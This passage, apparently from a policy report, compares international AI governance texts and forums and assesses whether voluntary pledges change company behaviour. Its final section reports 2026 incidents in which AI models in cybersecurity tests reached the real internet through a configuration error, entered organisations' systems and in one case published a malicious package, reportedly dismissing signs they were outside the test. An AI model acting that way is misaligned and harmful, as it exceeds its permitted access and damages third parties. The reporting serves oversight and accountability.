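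The organisations credit the ministerial summits with giving the region a foundation in AI ethics. But they describe many of the same difficulties that ministers listed in 2023. The region receives only 1.12% of global investment in AI, according to an index from the Chilean centre. Research is concentrated in a few countries, and more people are learning basic AI literacy than advanced skills. The leading models are trained mostly on English text and perform unevenly in the region's hundreds of indigenous languages.

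The organisations also describe the harms of AI. People in the region label data and moderate content under precarious conditions, often without labour protection or psychological support when the material is disturbing. Data centres need water in places that already have too little. The organisations repeatedly raise concerns about facial recognition, citing examples from Argentina, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic.

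They report that identity fraud in the region grew by 137% in 2024, and that incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio) rose by 255% between 2023 and 2024. Both figures deserve some caution because they come from Sumsub, which sells identity checks and gains when people worry about fraud. It is believable that both rose, but percentages this large can reflect a small number of cases at the start.

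The new roadmap addresses some of these difficulties, at least among the outputs that the OECD lists.

| Difficulty | What the organisations want | Listed output for 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power | Shared high-performance computing and a regional innovation fund | Studies and workshops |
| Data that few people can use | Open standards and better data governance | A regional data standard and work on sandboxes |
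| Deepfakes and disinformation | Strong security controls and independent checks on systems | A specialist group and a playbook |
| Shortage of advanced skills | Scholarships and schemes to keep or bring back experts | An online course on gender and AI |
| Poor conditions for data workers | Labour rights and psychological support | None |
| Weak performance in local languages | A fund that leading AI developers would help finance | None |
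| Mass biometric surveillance | A legal ban | None |
| Water and energy use | Compulsory disclosure | None, though the environment is one of the five areas |

The governments chose tasks that a working group can complete in a year without a new law or much money. That is a fair basis for a work plan, since a finished playbook is more useful than a fund that is never set up. Some of the larger demands are also beyond the region's control. For example, the developers of leading models have little reason to pay for digitising Quechua or Guaraní unless a large market requires it.

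Data work is different because each government could improve data labellers' pay and conditions through its own labour law, without the agreement of its neighbours or a foreign company. A country that acted alone might lose some of the work to a cheaper one, so setting a common minimum standard would be a good task for a regional group. Ministers raised the problem in 2023, using the researchers' wording, but have not included it in the first roadmap or among the main outputs of the second.

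The organisations also asked for legal bans on social scoring, lethal autonomous weapons, predictive policing based on profiles, and several other uses. UNESCO's Recommendation already opposes social scoring and mass surveillance, so banning those two would make an existing commitment legally binding. The other bans would need a new political agreement, which is unlikely to come from a process in which ministers stress each country's freedom to set its own policies.

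Finally, the organisations proposed a regional monitoring mechanism led by civil society and universities, working with governments. It would use public indicators and report regularly, including before each ministerial summit. The working group now both coordinates the roadmap and reviews its progress. Outside monitors could start by listing the 11 products from 2024 and recording which ones governments finished, where people can find them and who has used them.

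## How do the three texts compare, and who is left out?

The Hiroshima code is for companies that build the most advanced AI models. The Bletchley Declaration is mainly about how governments should work together to understand such models, while the Santiago Declaration covers what states in one region should do about all kinds of AI. None of them gives people or organisations harmed by AI a way to obtain compensation. More than 100 of the United Nations' 193 members, including most African countries, have joined none of the three initiatives.

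### The texts side by side

| | Hiroshima code | Bletchley Declaration | Santiago Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued it | The G7 | 28 countries and the EU | 20 governments in Latin America and the Caribbean |
| Whom it addresses | Organisations that develop advanced AI systems | Mainly the governments themselves, then frontier developers | Mainly the states that signed |
| Systems covered | The most advanced foundation models and generative AI | Mostly frontier AI | AI in general |
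| Harms that come first | Weapons and cyber attacks | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Harm to jobs, privacy and democracy, and new inequalities |
| Follow-up named in the text | Monitoring tools, and a review of the code when necessary | A research network and another meeting in 2024 | A working group to prepare a regional council |
| Supporting institution | The OECD | None | UNESCO and CAF |

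Which systems a text covers makes a large practical difference. Suppose a bank uses a simple scoring program that turns down loan applicants from a poor district. The program is far too basic to count as an advanced AI system, so the Hiroshima code does not apply. The Bletchley governments called fairness and bias critically important but planned no work of their own on them. Only the Santiago Declaration is mainly about problems like this one.

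The governments also had different ideas about who should make the rules. In Santiago, ministers and senior officials described states as best placed to regulate technology within an ethical framework. At Bletchley, governments agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach. The G7 addressed companies directly and left the role of the state for later.

### A hospital in Chile

An invented case shows how the three texts would work together. A company in a G7 country releases a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A criminal gang uses it to break into a public hospital's computers in Valparaíso and lock the patient records. The hospital cancels operations for a week and spends much of its annual budget on recovery.

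Under the Hiroshima code, the company should have tested the model for exactly this ability before release and reduced the danger enough that the model did not pose "unreasonable risks". The company may have left the ability in because security teams need it too, which the G7 accepts as a possible reason. After release, the company should watch for misuse, act on what it finds and keep a record of reported incidents.

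Under the Hiroshima AI Process, a company should share information with the relevant public authorities, "as appropriate". The G7 did not specify whether these include authorities in the country where an AI system causes damage. If the damage occurred in Chile, the company could therefore inform its own government but not Chile's. None of the 11 actions covers warning victims or paying for the damage.

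The code's introduction offers slightly more, stating that companies' activities should be in line with the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. Governments that adhere to the OECD guidelines, including Chile and the whole G7, must run a "national contact point", an office that hears complaints about companies and offers mediation. The hospital could complain to one of these offices, but the company could refuse to take part, and the office could not order it to pay. The hospital would have had this option even without the G7's code.

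The Bletchley Declaration concerns both the company and the two governments, since Chile and every G7 member took part. The text published by the UK government lists cybersecurity among its areas of special concern. Developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and the participating governments encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The governments themselves should identify shared risks, develop policies to address them and improve their ability to test models.

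The company's home government might well have tested this model, because all seven G7 members joined the separate testing plan on the summit's second day. Chile, where the harm took place, did not join, so it would have had no part in the tests and no claim to see the results, even if testers had noticed the danger months earlier.

The Santiago Declaration mostly concerns the Chilean state, which should have AI policies and effective institutions, take UNESCO's Recommendation and tools into account, and have begun to analyse whether it needs new laws. These steps would not necessarily have stopped the attack. UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, for example, is for systems that a public body plans to buy or use, and the hospital never bought this one. Ordinary cybersecurity, such as backups and prompt software updates, would have done more to protect the hospital.

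The Santiago Declaration is the only one of the three texts that mentions repairing harm. It describes due diligence as identifying the damage AI might do and taking timely measures to "prevent, mitigate or repair" it, and it includes private companies among those responsible. But it leaves the details to each country's legislation. A Chilean law might not reach a foreign company with no office or assets in Chile, and the company's own government did not sign the declaration.

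The hospital would therefore have to rely on insurance, a criminal case against the gang, or a lawsuit in Chile or the company's home country. A court might treat the Hiroshima code as evidence of what a careful developer does, which would help the hospital if the company had skipped the tests. It would help much less if the company had tested the model, found the risk acceptable and recorded its reasons, since the G7 left that judgement to developers.

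The three texts can reasonably be criticised for leaving out measures less demanding than a liability law, though it would be unfair to criticise them simply for not being one. A duty to warn other countries quickly about a dangerous capability would not have required agreement on compensation, and it might have given the hospital time to fix the flaw.

### Which texts refer to which

The governments drew on different earlier work. The G7 called its code a "living document" that builds on the OECD AI Principles, and promised to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The code does not name UNESCO.

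The Santiago Declaration, by contrast, names UNESCO's Recommendation repeatedly, in both the main text and the footnotes, and does not name the OECD. Most of its other sources are from the UN system, including Human Rights Council resolutions and the Secretary-General's plan for digital cooperation, which is the source of its complaint that developing countries are poorly represented.

UNESCO's Recommendation was probably easier for 20 very different governments to accept than the OECD's AI principles, because UNESCO's members had adopted it together. The OECD's work was known in Santiago, since all seven Latin American countries that adopted its principles in 2019 signed the declaration, but most of the other 13 signatories had no connection with those principles. UNESCO was also helping to pay for the meeting.

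The Bletchley Declaration names neither the OECD nor UNESCO. It refers four times to "existing international fora" but lists none. This wording suited a group that included China, which belongs to UNESCO but not the OECD, and the United States, which had only just returned to UNESCO. But it assigns no work to anyone, so a government could not use the declaration to find out which forum should deal with a particular risk.

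The three texts share one outside reference, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education. Each text mentions them as something AI should help achieve.

### How far the OECD and UNESCO agree

This difference in references matters less because the two organisations' principles are compatible. Both organisations want AI to respect human rights, treat people fairly, protect privacy and work safely, with human oversight and somebody accountable for the results. A government could follow both sets of principles, as Chile has tried to do.

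The OECD principles and UNESCO's Recommendation differ more on whether to use AI in the first place. Under the OECD principles, a police force that wants to put facial recognition cameras throughout a city centre should respect privacy and other rights, make sure the system is robust and secure, and answer for mistakes. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, it should also ask whether it needs AI for this purpose at all, and abandon the plan if it amounts to mass surveillance. UNESCO's text also gives governments much more to do on culture, gender and the environment.

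The organisations cooperate, though mostly outside the main work of the three initiatives. They have contact through the Global Partnership on AI and the Hiroshima process's joint projects. In 2021 they launched a shared website on AI policy with six other international bodies, and in 2024 they wrote a toolkit for the G7 on using AI in the public sector.

The OECD and UNESCO have kept their main tools separate. The OECD collects reports from companies, and UNESCO helps countries and public purchasers assess what they need. The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted the Friends Group's meeting in March 2026. UNESCO was not among the group's 26 partner organisations in October 2025, although the UN Development Programme was.

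Connecting the tools would be fairly simple. An official buying an AI system has to ask the supplier many of the questions in UNESCO's assessment, and a large supplier may already have answered some of them in its Hiroshima report. If the two organisations matched their questions, the official could use those answers and ask only for the rest. Small purchasing offices would gain the most because they often lack technical staff.

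### Which countries belong to what

The Hiroshima process has members beyond the G7 only through its Friends Group, so the group's membership list is the best one to compare with those of the two declarations. The comparison below uses the list that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in October 2025, plus Peru and Switzerland, which attended the March 2026 meeting as members.

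| Lists | Countries on both |
|---|---|
| Bletchley and Santiago | Brazil and Chile |
| Santiago and the Friends Group | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru |
| Bletchley and the Friends Group | At least 22 of the original 28, including the whole G7 |

The governments at Bletchley and those in the Hiroshima process's Friends Group are now largely the same. The main exceptions are Brazil, Saudi Arabia and China, which was at Bletchley but does not support the Hiroshima process.

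Chile is the only country known to be on all three lists of supporters. It did not play a major part in writing the Hiroshima or Bletchley texts, and it gains mostly information and contacts from belonging to all three groups. A hospital in Valparaíso would be no better off than one in Bolivia, which is on none of the lists.

At least six of the 20 Santiago signatories support the Hiroshima process. All six had adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and the only other Latin American country to do so was Brazil. In this region, Japan has mainly attracted governments already working with the OECD. The smaller Caribbean and Central American signatories have the fewest experts of their own and so the most to gain from the Hiroshima group's training courses, but Costa Rica was the only one of them on the October 2025 list of supporters.

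### The argument over representation

The United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024 by an advisory body to the Secretary-General, gives the best-known figures on who is left out. It examines seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The report concludes that fairness requires more countries to have a meaningful role in decisions about AI.

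Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly*, a reply to the UN's draft report, argued that it made sense for the seven G7 countries to take the lead because AI had advanced furthest there. It also said the UN's reasoning for claiming a "global governance deficit" was thin.

The count exaggerates the exclusion in two ways. First, the advisers left out the UNESCO Recommendation and two 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions. According to *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus, with 123 countries sponsoring the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and 145 sponsoring the second, on helping countries develop their abilities. Second, the sample contained no regional texts, so a country that had signed only the Santiago Declaration would still be counted as excluded.

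Together, the October 2025 list of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and the country lists for the Bletchley and Santiago declarations contain 78 different countries. The Friends Group has grown since then, but even if none of its new members were already on one of these lists, more than 100 UN members would still not be part of any of the three initiatives. Only four of Africa's 54 countries were on any of the lists: Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

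The Brookings reply explains why the G7 countries started first. It is less convincing as a reason for other countries to stay outside, because AI also affects countries that do not develop it. The hospital in Valparaíso could just as easily be in Accra or Dhaka. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian research organisation, warns that AI could also widen economic disparities and concentrate power in a few countries and technology companies.

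Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that inclusion depends more on giving countries practical capabilities than on "seats at the table". They propose international funding for training and infrastructure, and rules that countries short of staff can introduce in stages. They also want contracts with foreign suppliers to include clauses against lock-in, so that a ministry can switch to another company's system without starting again.

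Capability and representation are hard to separate. A seat is of little use to a government with nobody qualified to fill it, as the researchers say, but a country that receives training and cheap computing from a richer one, without any say in the terms, may struggle to object to its supplier's rules later. Avoiding lock-in, which the researchers themselves want, requires some bargaining power.

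Civil society groups also had too few places. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Global Partners Digital (2023), a human rights organisation, complained that the organisers had invited only a handful of them. Others could hold events on the sidelines but received no money or other support, which made the offer of little use to small groups from cities such as Nairobi or Lima.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

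The UN responded to these complaints with two new bodies, whose terms the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise the evidence on AI for governments every year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to all member states as well as companies, researchers and civil society.

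The UN panel does much the same work as Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley. The panel has a wider scope and a mandate from all member states, while Bengio's report started several years earlier and concentrates on the most capable models. Two reports may be better than one if they reach the same conclusions independently, but governments could also quote whichever they prefer.

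The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the work the dialogue built on. One report had found that AI governance was largely voluntary and concentrated at company level. Another, by the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, proposed standards that different countries' systems could share, including common incident reporting and crisis procedures.

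The main proposal from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives, help their rules work together and support evidence-based assessments. It would not create a global regulator. A partnerships hub would help governments and other organisations with similar aims share knowledge and collaborate.

Chatham House compares the approach with the UN's climate panel, its aviation agency and the World Health Organization. The climate panel is the closest match, because it assesses research and makes no rules. Countries have to follow the aviation agency's standards or declare where they differ, and they must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours once they judge that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The Geneva proposal includes no similar duty to report AI incidents, though one would have given Chile a warning if the same model had already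 attacked hospitals elsewhere.

The two leading AI powers disagreed at the meeting about what governance is for. The United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither position had much to do with the dangers both countries had recognised at Bletchley. The UN can include both in talks with everyone else, but a dialogue that needs broad agreement will struggle to go further than those two want.

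### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting began, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organisation in July 2025, and it will have its headquarters in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the ceremony.

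SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) explains how it will work. A council of members takes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. There are three priorities:

- helping countries develop AI skills and gain access to the technology, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, including through open-source projects
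- supporting the UN's work on AI and development

None of these involves testing dangerous models or setting limits for developers. The agreement is a treaty, unlike the three texts of 2023, but it mainly binds governments to run an organisation together. That organisation is still more solid than the working group that the Santiago governments have instead of a council.

Eight more countries joined soon after the ceremony, bringing the total to 37. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) puts the number of founding members at 38 and reports that China was the first of them to approve the agreement. The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

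The organisation's 37 members have roughly 40% of the world's population, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. SESEC, which follows Chinese technical standards for European standards bodies, cites a higher Chinese estimate, that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Still, 25 of the 37 were on none of the lists from Bletchley, Santiago and the Friends Group. Thirteen of the 37 are African, and only Kenya among them had been on a list before.

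Analysts cited by TNW see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7 process. The membership partly supports this description, since no G7 or OECD member has joined. But the division is far from complete:

| Also took part in | Members of China's organisation |
|---|---|
| Bletchley | China, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya |
| Santiago | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| The Friends Group | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Serbia, Vietnam |

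Brazil has done the most to avoid committing to a single group. It adopted the OECD's principles, took part at Bletchley, signed in Santiago, observed the Friends Group's meeting in Tokyo and then became a founding member in Shanghai.

SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and considers it an open question whether the organisation will lead to real variety or to the spread of Chinese standards. Much will probably depend on what members are given. A health ministry gains some independence if it receives a free Chinese model that it can download, modify and run on its own computers, but it exchanges one dependency for another if it receives a complete system that only one company can maintain. The same question applies to American and Japanese training programmes, though they have attracted less suspicion in Europe.

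### Are so many forums a good thing?

Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that different forums suit different tasks, that several centres working in parallel can adapt quickly, and that a failure at one need not stop the rest.

Events since 2023 give this view some support. The government institutes and Bengio's team carried on after the AI summits changed direction and the United States stopped backing his report. The United States will still discuss AI in the G7 and the OECD after it leaves UNESCO. A single world organisation would have been much more vulnerable to each of these decisions.

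The division of work among the three groups is weak because it has never been complete. All three left binding rules to national governments or other forums, and each could reasonably expect others to do the rest. None of them covers the hospital's problem, because it involves a developer in one country, a criminal who could be anywhere and a victim somewhere else.

The opposite view is that with so many forums, governments can choose the least demanding one. Takshashila's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from an Indian research institution, describes AI rules as splitting along geopolitical lines and concludes that in 2025 every major power chose innovation over accountability.

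China's choices fit this view fairly well. It joined the Bletchley Declaration, which required almost nothing, but not the testing plan or the Seoul ministers' statement on risk thresholds. It then founded an organisation in which nobody will ask for testing or risk thresholds. The American record fits less well. The United States joined the testing plan in 2023, but under a different president it refused to sign the Paris statement, which also demanded little, because it disliked the text's direction more than any burden it imposed.

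The search for weaker rules explains little about why most other countries join these forums. Indonesia and Kenya took part at Bletchley, support the Hiroshima process and have joined China's organisation. Joining that organisation did not release them from anything they had accepted in the other two. They more likely want what each forum offers, such as courses, computing power and useful contacts, which is sensible for governments that cannot build these alone.

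There is also no strong global agreement for governments to escape from. The Council of Europe's convention comes closest, and so far only the European Union has ratified it. Merging the forums would not make governments more willing to accept binding rules. A single body that needed the consent of both the United States and China would probably settle on something close to the Bletchley Declaration.

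Fragmentation does more harm when a task needs a single point of contact, and incident reporting is the clearest example. Governments have announced or discussed separate arrangements between the United States and China, within the G7 and within the G20. Chile belongs to neither group, so officials trying to help the hospital would have no right to use any of these arrangements.

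## Do voluntary declarations change what companies and governments do?

Voluntary texts have changed what AI companies publish and what some legislators write. There is much less evidence that they change how companies test, secure or release their models. Researchers have scored companies that made promises, but have not compared them with similar companies that made none. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems during security tests. There is no sign that any of these companies disclosed the incidents because of the Hiroshima code or the Bletchley Declaration.

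### Arguments for and against

The usual argument for voluntary texts is that they are faster to agree. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says in its guidelines for businesses that laws lag behind a complex and fast-moving technology, and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. Japan therefore sets goals and relies on companies to reach them voluntarily. The G7 finished the Hiroshima code in months, whereas the Council of Europe's treaty on AI has taken years.

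Voluntary texts can also attract governments that would never accept the same rules if they were binding, as the Bletchley Declaration did with the United States and China. They give officials in different countries a common vocabulary, and legislators can later turn parts of them into law. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies can try out different ways of keeping a voluntary promise. A company with a legal duty is more likely to focus on limiting its legal risk.

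The same researchers set out the case against voluntary declarations. A company can stay away, sign and do nothing, carry out only the easy parts, or act in ways that nobody can check. There is usually no penalty, and often no monitoring. A public promise can therefore create the impression that a company has changed when it hasn't, which does harm if it persuades legislators to wait. Even a sincere company may struggle, because it pays for expensive precautions that its competitors skip.

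The two sides disagree less about the texts than about whether governments will tighten them later or let them become a substitute for rules.

### How could anyone tell?

A pledge has an effect only if it leads a company to do something it would not have done anyway. This is hard to show because AI companies have their own reasons to behave well. A developer that tests its chatbot to avoid embarrassment will largely meet almost any pledge about testing, whether or not it signed one.

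Good evidence of an effect would be a practice that spread among signatories soon after they signed, but not among comparable companies that hadn't signed. Stronger evidence would be a costly decision, such as delaying a release, with internal documents showing that the company changed its plans after someone raised the pledge. Evidence against an effect is easier to find. If signatories miss a deadline for something cheap and simple, the pledge probably had little influence on them.

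Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, for example six months after making it, partly to clarify whether they have changed anything. Such reports would help, though a company has an interest in crediting its good behaviour to its promises.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, three months before the G7 published the Hiroshima code, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments cover many of the same topics as the code, including red-teaming, sharing information, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content.

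Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They gave a company a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

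The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they make no such models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
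| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. There are also good reasons to keep some security details secret. But for each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so others could probably have published more.

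High scores are also weak evidence that the commitments changed what companies do. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, because some commitments were too vague to judge strictly. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

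The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The study has no scores from before July 2023 or from companies that never signed, so it cannot show how much difference the pledge made.

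Government testing is the best candidate for a real change. Of the 16 companies scored, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. They earned it by signing agreements that gave the American AI safety institute access to their models. That institute did not exist when the two companies made their commitments.

### What the Seoul commitments produced

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to assess because they required each company to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so.

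The other 12 companies are some of the best evidence that a voluntary pledge can change what companies do. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such a framework before the Seoul summit. Several others, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published theirs within about a week of the deadline. Some might have written one eventually, but the timing suggests the pledge at least made them do it sooner.

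The frameworks' contents are less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 12 for the non-profit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores cover only what the companies wrote, so a company might act more or less carefully than its framework suggests. The benchmark was also stricter than anything the companies had promised in Seoul, and industries such as aviation have had decades to develop their methods.

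A hypothetical company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one AI company has already put each of these practices in writing. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the median was 20% and the hypothetical company would score 75%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which was the main point of the Seoul commitments. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, much as the G7 used "as appropriate" in the Hiroshima code.

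Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies' own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold companies accountable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and argues for independent reviews. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commission such reviews.

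### When a company weakens its promise

A company can usually change a voluntary commitment whenever it likes. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allowed the company to relax these requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI reasoned that such a release could greatly increase the danger to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that danger. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI said it would confirm that the other release had happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also stay more protective than the other developer.

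There is some logic to this, because if anyone can already get help with a cyber attack from a competitor's model, refusing the same help protects fewer people. But the least careful developer then influences everyone else's standards. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards across the industry could fall together. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the other developer would slow such a decline, but each company could stay slightly safer than the last one to lower its standards while all of them became less safe.

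The revision did not clearly break the Seoul commitments, which let companies set their own thresholds. OpenAI explained its changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They also found that without a record of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

### Japan's AI law and guidelines

Japan, which led the G7 process, has both a voluntary AI framework and an AI law, and the link to Hiroshima is much clearer in the framework. The framework, a set of AI guidelines for business first published in April 2024, includes a part on advanced AI systems based on the Hiroshima principles. It also includes an instruction for developers of such systems to follow the Hiroshima code.

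Japan's AI guidelines are not binding, but public contracts give some of them more force. NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* explains that in May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency told ministries to apply the guidelines' common principles when they buy generative AI, so a supplier that ignores those principles could lose business. However, the common principles are separate from the part of the guidelines based on the Hiroshima Process, so the purchasing rules do not necessarily make suppliers follow the Hiroshima code.

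According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the AI law Japan passed in 2025 has no penalties, but the government can give guidance to a business that fails to meet its obligations and can publish the company's name. Being named may be a serious threat to a large Japanese company that cares about its reputation, but less of one to a foreign developer with few Japanese customers.

Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) describes the guideline issued under Article 13 of the law as "in accordance with international norms". The phrase could refer to the Hiroshima code, the OECD AI Principles, UNESCO's Recommendation or all three. It shows that officials wanted Japan's approach to fit with other countries', but it is not by itself evidence that they borrowed from any particular text.

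### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary in a different sense, because a developer that refuses to sign it must still comply with the AI Act. The Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable models, and signing the code is one way to show that they are meeting them. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

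The definition of an AI system in the EU AI Act is closely based on the OECD's, and this is the clearest example of borrowing. The link between the code of practice and the texts of 2023 is weaker. Under the Act, the AI Office had to take "international approaches" into account when it organised the drafting, but legislators did not name any. The code of practice covers testing, security and incidents, as the Hiroshima code does, and uses safety frameworks and risk thresholds, as the Seoul commitments do. Many of the same companies and experts took part in all of these discussions, so some influence is likely. The resemblance alone does not prove it, because anyone writing safety rules for AI models would probably include testing and security.

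Meta had joined both the White House and Seoul commitments but refused to sign the EU's code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta may have had a point about the details, but critics of voluntary pledges would expect a company to refuse a commitment that a regulator might use after making others that nobody could enforce.

### The Council of Europe's convention

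The Council of Europe's convention has the best-documented links to the texts of 2023. Its drafters took their definition of an AI system from the one the OECD adopted on 8 November 2023. The convention's explanatory report also lists the OECD and UNESCO recommendations among its sources. It names the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 leaders' statements on the Hiroshima AI Process among the political declarations that inspired the negotiations.

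Only the definition is a clear case of copied wording. "Inspired" could mean that negotiators took a specific idea from Bletchley or just that they wanted to acknowledge it. The convention's main subjects, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, had concerned the Council of Europe for decades. Its principles on transparency, accountability and privacy resemble those of the OECD and UNESCO, but most texts on AI ethics have similar ones.

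### From company pledges to California law

Voluntary promises have become law most directly in California, where many leading AI developers are based. Senator Wiener's office, which promoted SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, said the law "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning companies' promises to test their models and establish safety protocols. That description fits the White House and Seoul pledges better than the Hiroshima code. The law aimed to hold all large developers to the same standard.

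Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. The fine answers one of the main objections to voluntary pledges, but companies still write the frameworks and can make their commitments vague enough to be hard to break. Stelling and colleagues also say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

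### What three companies disclosed in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three other developers then disclosed incidents of their own. All of these happened in tests built or run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models.

In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them, and they reached real organisations.

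| Company | What it disclosed | When and how the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and later a fourth incident | Its own reports, on 30 July and in September |
| Meta | Access to one organisation's systems | A company statement on 5 August |
| Google | Access to three companies' systems in May | Confirmation on 18 September, after a newspaper report |

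Anthropic gave by far the most detail. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. It found the three incidents on 23 and 24 July, notified the affected organisations it could reach from 27 July, and published its findings three days later. In one incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

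In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, after further analysis, it concluded instead that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also disclosed the fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

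Meta's first statement was much shorter. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like those in the earlier cases, and the company promised a full account after its investigation. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributed the incident to a configuration error.

Google confirmed its incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin (2026)). Irregular said that it had informed the relevant AI companies in late July, at least seven weeks before Google's confirmation. Google had contacted the affected companies, but did not think the public needed to know, because its model had caused no harm and had stopped once it identified the targets as real (Willison (2026)).

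### Did the declarations make a difference?

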